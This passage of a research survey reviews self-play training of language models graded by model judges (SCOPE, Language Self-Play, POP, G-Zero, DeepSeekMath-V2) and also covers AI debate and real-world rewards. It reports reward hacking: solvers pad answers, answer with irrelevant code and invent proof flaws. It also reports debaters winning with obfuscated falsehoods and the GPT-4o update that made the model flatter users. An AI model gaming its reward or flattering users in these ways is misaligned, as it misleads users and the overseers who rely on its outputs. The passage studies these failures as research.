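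A longer experiment with matched conditions could separate these causes. Researchers would train Qwen3-4B-Base with the same agreement reward for at least 2,000 steps, with some runs on gated Python tasks and others on mathematics problems. Both groups would use the same numbers of distinct problems, say 128 and 4,096, with several runs at each size and controls trained on correct answers. If the Python runs also collapsed, the earlier ones were probably too short to show it. If only the mathematics runs collapsed, the type of task would be the likely cause. Further runs on gated Python tasks where the initial majority answer was wrong would show whether the gate provides any protection when agreement and accuracy diverge.

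## Writing and research tasks: self-play graded by a language model

A majority vote works only if separate attempts can reach the same answer, as they can on a mathematics problem. Two good essays on the same subject may not share a sentence. No program can mark a research report right or wrong either, since an accurate and thorough report can still miss the point or be unreadable. Developers who want to train a model on such work usually use another language model to judge its quality.

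Some graders are reward models, networks trained on many recorded comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Others apply a rubric written for the task. A solver can learn to exploit the mistakes of either kind. In self-play, the grader is also often a copy of the solver, and it isn't obvious what a model can learn from its own grades.

### The gap between judging and generating

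Self-play of this kind can work only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them. Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is to have a model write several answers and choose the best. If $u$ is an answer's true quality, the gap is

$$\mathbb E[u(y_{\text{chosen}})]-\mathbb E[u(y)]$$

where $y$ is a single answer and $y_{\text{chosen}}$ is the one the model picked.

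Suppose half of a model's essays are good. The model writes two at a time and picks one, and when only one is good, it picks that one 80% of the time. Both essays are good in 25% of pairs and exactly one is good in 50%, so the chosen essay is good 65% of the time. The gap between the chosen essays and the model's average is 15 percentage points, and training the model towards its chosen essays can improve it. If it chose at random, the gap would be zero. If it picked the good essay only 40% of the time, perhaps because it prefers long essays and the long ones are padded, the chosen essay would be good only 45% of the time and training would make the model worse.

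When a model is trained on the majority vote among its own answers, those answers become more alike, and the vote gradually loses its advantage over a single answer. Self-play on open-ended tasks therefore needs a way to keep the judge better at assessing answers than the solver is at producing them.

### SCOPE: a judge that has read the source

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, gave the judge a document that the solver doesn't see. Their system starts with three copies of one model. The proposer and the solver learn, while the judge stays fixed. Each task goes through four steps:

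1. The proposer reads a Wikipedia article, searches for related material and writes a task. It may ask for a long answer, a summary, a plan or a piece of writing.
2. The judge checks that the task relates to the article and names things clearly enough for the solver to look them up. It then uses the article to write a rubric, which has three to five criteria according to Kwan and colleagues' project page.
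3. The solver receives only the task. It can search up to five times before it answers.
4. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is the share of criteria met.

If the solver's average score on a task is $\bar g$, the proposer's difficulty reward is $1-2|\bar g-\tfrac12|$. R-Zero uses the same formula, but with the share of attempts that agree instead of the rubric score. The solver trains only on tasks with an average score between 0.2 and 0.8. The proposer and solver take turns training, with 20 updates each per round.

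Suppose an article describes a bridge that collapsed in a flood, and the task is to explain why the town built a new one. The rubric might require the answer to mention the flood, its year and the cost of the new bridge, and to give a clear explanation. An answer written from memory may meet only the last criterion, while one based on a successful search may meet all four. GRPO then reinforces the searches and the writing that led to the better answer.

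Kwan and colleagues express the judge's advantage as a condition. The rubric must be easier to predict from the task and the document together than from the task alone:

$$H(\text{rubric}\mid\text{task and document})<H(\text{rubric}\mid\text{task})$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. SCOPE can therefore add information from Wikipedia, unlike a model that votes on its own answers. But the condition doesn't ensure that the rubric rewards good work. A rubric made of trivia from the article would satisfy it too.

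### SCOPE's results

The researchers compared SCOPE with GRPO on about 9,000 existing prompts, which came with rubrics from stronger models. Both methods used the same base-model judge. The table shows results after three rounds. The first score column is the average over eight open-ended benchmarks, the second is the average over seven benchmarks of short factual questions, and the last is the score on one of the eight open-ended benchmarks.

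| Model | Training | Open-ended | Short questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 24.4 | 45.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Existing prompts | 33.4 | 56.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SCOPE | 34.8 | 59.7 | 13.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.7 | 54.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Existing prompts | 41.5 | 60.7 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | SCOPE | 43.1 | 61.8 | 28.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | None | 30.7 | 40.0 | 14.8 |
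| OLMo-3-7B | Existing prompts | 39.0 | 48.6 | 12.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | SCOPE | 38.5 | 49.2 | 18.7 |

SCOPE's own tasks worked about as well as the existing ones but took more compute, because the system also had to train the proposer, write rubrics and filter tasks.

Part of the improvement came from learning to use the search tool. Kwan and colleagues note that the models first learned the required search format in round one. That round produced 6.5 of the 10.4 points Qwen2.5 gained on open-ended tasks, and 5.1 of the 7.8 OLMo gained.

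To find out what Qwen3 learned afterwards, the researchers combined the searches of one version with the writing of another, and found that both skills had improved. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, replacing the first round's searches with the third round's added 3.6 points, and replacing the writing added 0.9. On questions that need only one fact, replacing the searches added 0.6 points and replacing the writing added 2.7.

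The creative-writing results are harder to interpret. Training on the existing prompts lowered two of the three models' scores, while SCOPE raised all three. Kwan and colleagues suggest that skills learned on document-based tasks carried over. But when they removed writing tasks from SCOPE's mixture, Qwen3's score fell to 20.3, below its score before training. Practice at writing therefore seems a better explanation for the gain, and the existing prompts may have done worse because they contained a different mix of tasks.

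Three more rounds raised Qwen3's open-ended average from 43.1 to 44.8, but each round added less than the one before.

### What SCOPE needs to stay stable

The researchers also trained Qwen3 without some parts of the system:

| Version | Open-ended average after three rounds |
|---|---|
| Full SCOPE | 43.1 |
| Proposer stops learning after round one | 40.5 |
| No checks on tasks | 37.4 |
| No penalty for long answers | 32.8 |

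With a fixed proposer, the tasks became too easy, and the solver's average rubric score rose to 0.71. Without the checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that had little to do with the article but still got middling scores. Without the length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers because the judge tended to give them higher scores. Eventually the solver cut its reasoning short to leave more room for the answer, and training collapsed.

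The last two versions kept pace with full SCOPE until the third round but ended below the untrained model's 37.7, so the problem would not have shown up in a shorter experiment. As with the guide in Lean self-play, people had to notice how the models exploited the reward and then design rules to prevent it.

Kwan and colleagues then varied the size of the judge during the second round and found that writing the rubric was harder than checking answers against it. Using models of 4 to 32 billion parameters to apply the rubric changed the open-ended average by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubric lowered the average by 2.8 points, while using a 32-billion-parameter model raised it by only 0.5. The smallest model often left out specific facts from the article, so almost any answer on the subject could meet its criteria.

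### Language Self-Play: a reward model from outside

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate reward model as the judge. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct writes requests as the proposer and answers them as the solver. Training rewards the solver for raising the reward model's score and the proposer for lowering it, so the basic game is zero-sum.

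In the published examples, the proposer moves towards impossible requests, which a zero-sum reward encourages. After 500 iterations, it generated a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generated a request for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a scuba tank with 12 litres of air. After 1,500, the request was for a new programming language, with a working compiler, in under 1,000 characters.

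The solver also learned to exploit one of the reward models the researchers tried by answering most requests with Python code, even where code was no help. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a second score. A frozen copy of the starting model assigns it by checking seven criteria, such as whether the request is clear and the answer useful. Both players earn this score, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The researchers report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

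GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the untrained model's on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 requests. The model trained by self-play won 40.6% of comparisons, and the model trained with GRPO on an existing set of requests won 40.9%. (The untrained model would win a third of comparisons against itself and tie another third.) Self-play starting from the GRPO model raised its win rate to 43.1%. With 805 requests, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so chance could account for that increase.

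Self-play therefore supplied the requests, but the reward still came from outside. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on preference data that people and AI systems had selected together. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model's scores limits how good the solver can become.

### POP: comparing the best and worst answers

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes POP, a system that also gives the judge a document the solver cannot see. The model reads a passage, such as part of a medical article, and writes a question with a reference answer. It then answers the question 32 times without the passage. Given the passage again, it writes a rubric of up to five criteria and scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion.

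POP keeps only the answers with the highest and lowest scores and trains the model on them with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. To stop the model from learning that longer answers are better, it discards pairs whose lengths differ by more than 100 words. POP does not train the proposer, and it trains the model on the results only once.

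The researchers tested two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on health questions, creative writing and two instruction-following tests. POP raised every score by 0.8 to 4.9 points. They also trained the models to imitate the reference answers, which the model had written while it could see the passage. Imitation did worse than POP on all but one test, so the model learned more from comparing its own attempts than from copying answers written with more information.

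POP's judge was unreliable. On health questions, its ranking of all the answers correlated at only 0.34 with that of a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. Choosing only the answers it ranked best and worst still produced a useful signal, because GPT-4o mini ranked the best at least as high as the worst in 85% of cases.

Giving the judge the passage made little difference. Without it, the agreement on best and worst answers was still 82%, and the trained model's score on health questions fell only from 29.6 to about 29. The results are stronger evidence for using documents to generate varied questions than for using them to improve grading.

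### G-Zero: a hint instead of a judge

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, did without a judge. The proposer writes a question $q$ and a hint $h$. The solver first answers without the hint, producing tokens $a_1,\dots,a_T$. The proposer's reward is based on how much less likely this answer becomes once the solver can see the hint:

$$\delta=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid q,a_{<t})-\log\pi(a_t\mid q,h,a_{<t})\big]$$

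For example, the question might ask for a letter turning down a job, and the hint might suggest thanking the employer. If the first draft was blunt, the hint makes the draft's wording less likely. If each token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5, $\delta$ is about 0.18. The solver then writes a second answer while it can see the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer that answer even without the hint.

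A large $\delta$ means the hint changed the answer, but not necessarily for the better. For example, a hint to write like a pirate would also make the first draft less likely. The researchers prove that an idealised form of the method approaches the best possible policy, but only if the hinted answer is usually better, which is uncertain. In practice, they reward the proposer for a large $\delta$ but train the solver only on the half of pairs with the smallest $\delta$, partly because a large $\delta$ may mean the hint gave away the answer.

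After two rounds, the average score rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Four of the seven scores in this average come from versions of the same test, IFEval. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 3.7 points and Qwen lost 0.5. Qwen's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although less than a fifth of its training pairs involved mathematics or code.

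Qwen models can improve at mathematics from almost any training signal, so a run with irrelevant hints would help show how much the real hints contributed. Two rounds are also too few to show whether G-Zero would avoid the collapse that He and colleagues observed with other intrinsic rewards.

### How independent are the evaluations?

If the same kind of judge supplies both the reward and the final score, the score will overstate the ability of a solver that has learned to produce what such judges rate highly. The table shows how far each system avoids this problem.

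| System | Judge in training | Other outside input | Grader in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Copy of the starting model | Wikipedia, search tool | GPT-5.4 mini; GPT-5 mini for short questions |
| Language Self-Play | Skywork reward model and a copy of the starting model | Templates for requests | GPT-4o |
| POP | Copy of the starting model | Medical articles, book abstracts, web pages | GPT-4.1 mini; a program for IFEval |
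| G-Zero | None | List of task types, hand-written filters | Qwen3-235B for AlpacaEval; automatic checks for IFEval and AIME |

All four evaluations use a different model from the training judge, so a solver can't score well just by exploiting the training judge's quirks. But language models share some biases, such as favoring long answers, and every result in Language Self-Play is subject to them.

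The strongest evidence comes from tests with checkable answers. SCOPE gained 7.8 to 13.8 points on short questions, where GPT-5 mini judged only whether an answer was correct. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, POP gained 4.9 and 2.0 points on the strictest measure, and G-Zero gained 0.7 and 1.1. These tests measure knowledge, search and how well a model follows instructions. Showing that a model writes better essays would require blind comparisons by human readers, which cost much more.

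### DeepSeekMath-V2: training the judge

A fixed judge may also fall behind as the solver improves. *J-Zero* (2026) proposes a judge that evolves with the proposer and solver. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a judge for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check. They found that models often declared a proof correct despite obvious errors, so at the start the models were little better at checking proofs than at writing them.

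The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to describe a proof's flaws and predict the score. If it predicted $s'$ and the mathematician gave $s$, its reward was $1-|s'-s|$.

The verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's criticisms, and the researchers used these scores to train a second judge, the meta-verifier, to check whether the flaws are real. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

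The solver writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward, provided it follows the required format, is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the solver's own score, and $m$ is the quality of its self-assessment. A solver that writes a hopeless proof and claims it is perfect earns 0. If it describes the flaws accurately, it earns 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

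As the solver improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the researchers began to generate labels with repeated checks. The verifier examines each proof many times, and the meta-verifier confirms or rejects the flaws it reports. If the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing a particular flaw, 64 independent checks have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. The extra compute lets the verifier keep finding errors as the solver improves, but it doesn't help with the kinds of error that the verifier always misses.

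Automatic labels replaced human ones entirely in the last two rounds of training. The system still depended on the experts' earlier scores, human-written grading standards and problems from human competitions. It had no proposer, so it was self-play only in the sense that the judge trained on the solver's new proofs.

Mathematicians graded the competition proofs, so the final tests are more independent than those of the other systems. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. This took a great deal of compute, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 checks of each proof. The result shows that a model can train well with a learned judge instead of an exact verifier. It may not extend to essays, because experts usually agree on whether a proof is valid but agree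 much less on what makes an essay good.

### Debate

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another way to help a judge. Two copies of a model take turns arguing for different answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, like Go.

The case for debate is that an opponent helps the judge find flaws. Suppose a research report claims that a drug halved the number of deaths in a trial. A judge who reads only the report may accept this. An opponent who has read the trial's data can point out that the patients who received the drug were on average ten years younger than the others, and the judge then has to check only that fact. If exposing a false claim is easier than defending one, the best strategy for a debater is to be honest.

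Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can directly check answers to problems in the class NP, which have short proofs. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes finding the winner in many board games. In a small experiment, a classifier was used to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them.

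The main objection to debate is that it rewards winning, and a persuasive falsehood might win. Barnes and Christiano described a particularly difficult form of this problem in *Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without either side knowing where it is. The honest debater then can't point to the error, even though both debaters are equally capable.

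Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested debate as self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Their debaters argued about questions on a story that the judge, another language model, could not read. The judge chose the right answer more often after the debaters had trained to win. When a single model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent, the judge's accuracy didn't improve in this way.

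This is encouraging, but the questions had known answers, and the debaters could settle many disputes by quoting the story. Debate might therefore help check the facts in a research report. It seems less suited to judging whether a short story is moving, since two honest critics could disagree about that without either being wrong.

### Rewards measured in the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want to rely less on judges. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that people who grade a plan before anyone tries it can't reward a good idea they don't appreciate. They suggest rewarding an agent for measured results instead. A health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a tutor from exam results. The user's goals would determine which measurements count, and their feedback would correct a poor choice of measurements.

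Such rewards would add information that neither the model nor its judge has. Similarly, Kuba and colleagues expect Language Self-Play to go beyond existing human knowledge only when AI systems can collect their own data from the physical world.

The main objection is that a measurement is rarely the goal itself. Sedatives can lower a resting heart rate, and a tutor can raise exam results by teaching only what is likely to be on the exam. Results can also take a long time to arrive, and faster computers would not shorten the experiments that produce them. If a model proposes experiments that take ten weeks each, a group of eight attempts requires eight laboratories, or 80 weeks in one.

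Most of the evidence so far comes from results that arrive within seconds. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its suggestion model on whether programmers accepted each suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with Online RL* (2025), it reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o for which it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so flattering that the company began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI concluded that this reward and other changes had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The ratings measured whether users liked an answer at the time, but not whether it later proved to be good advice.
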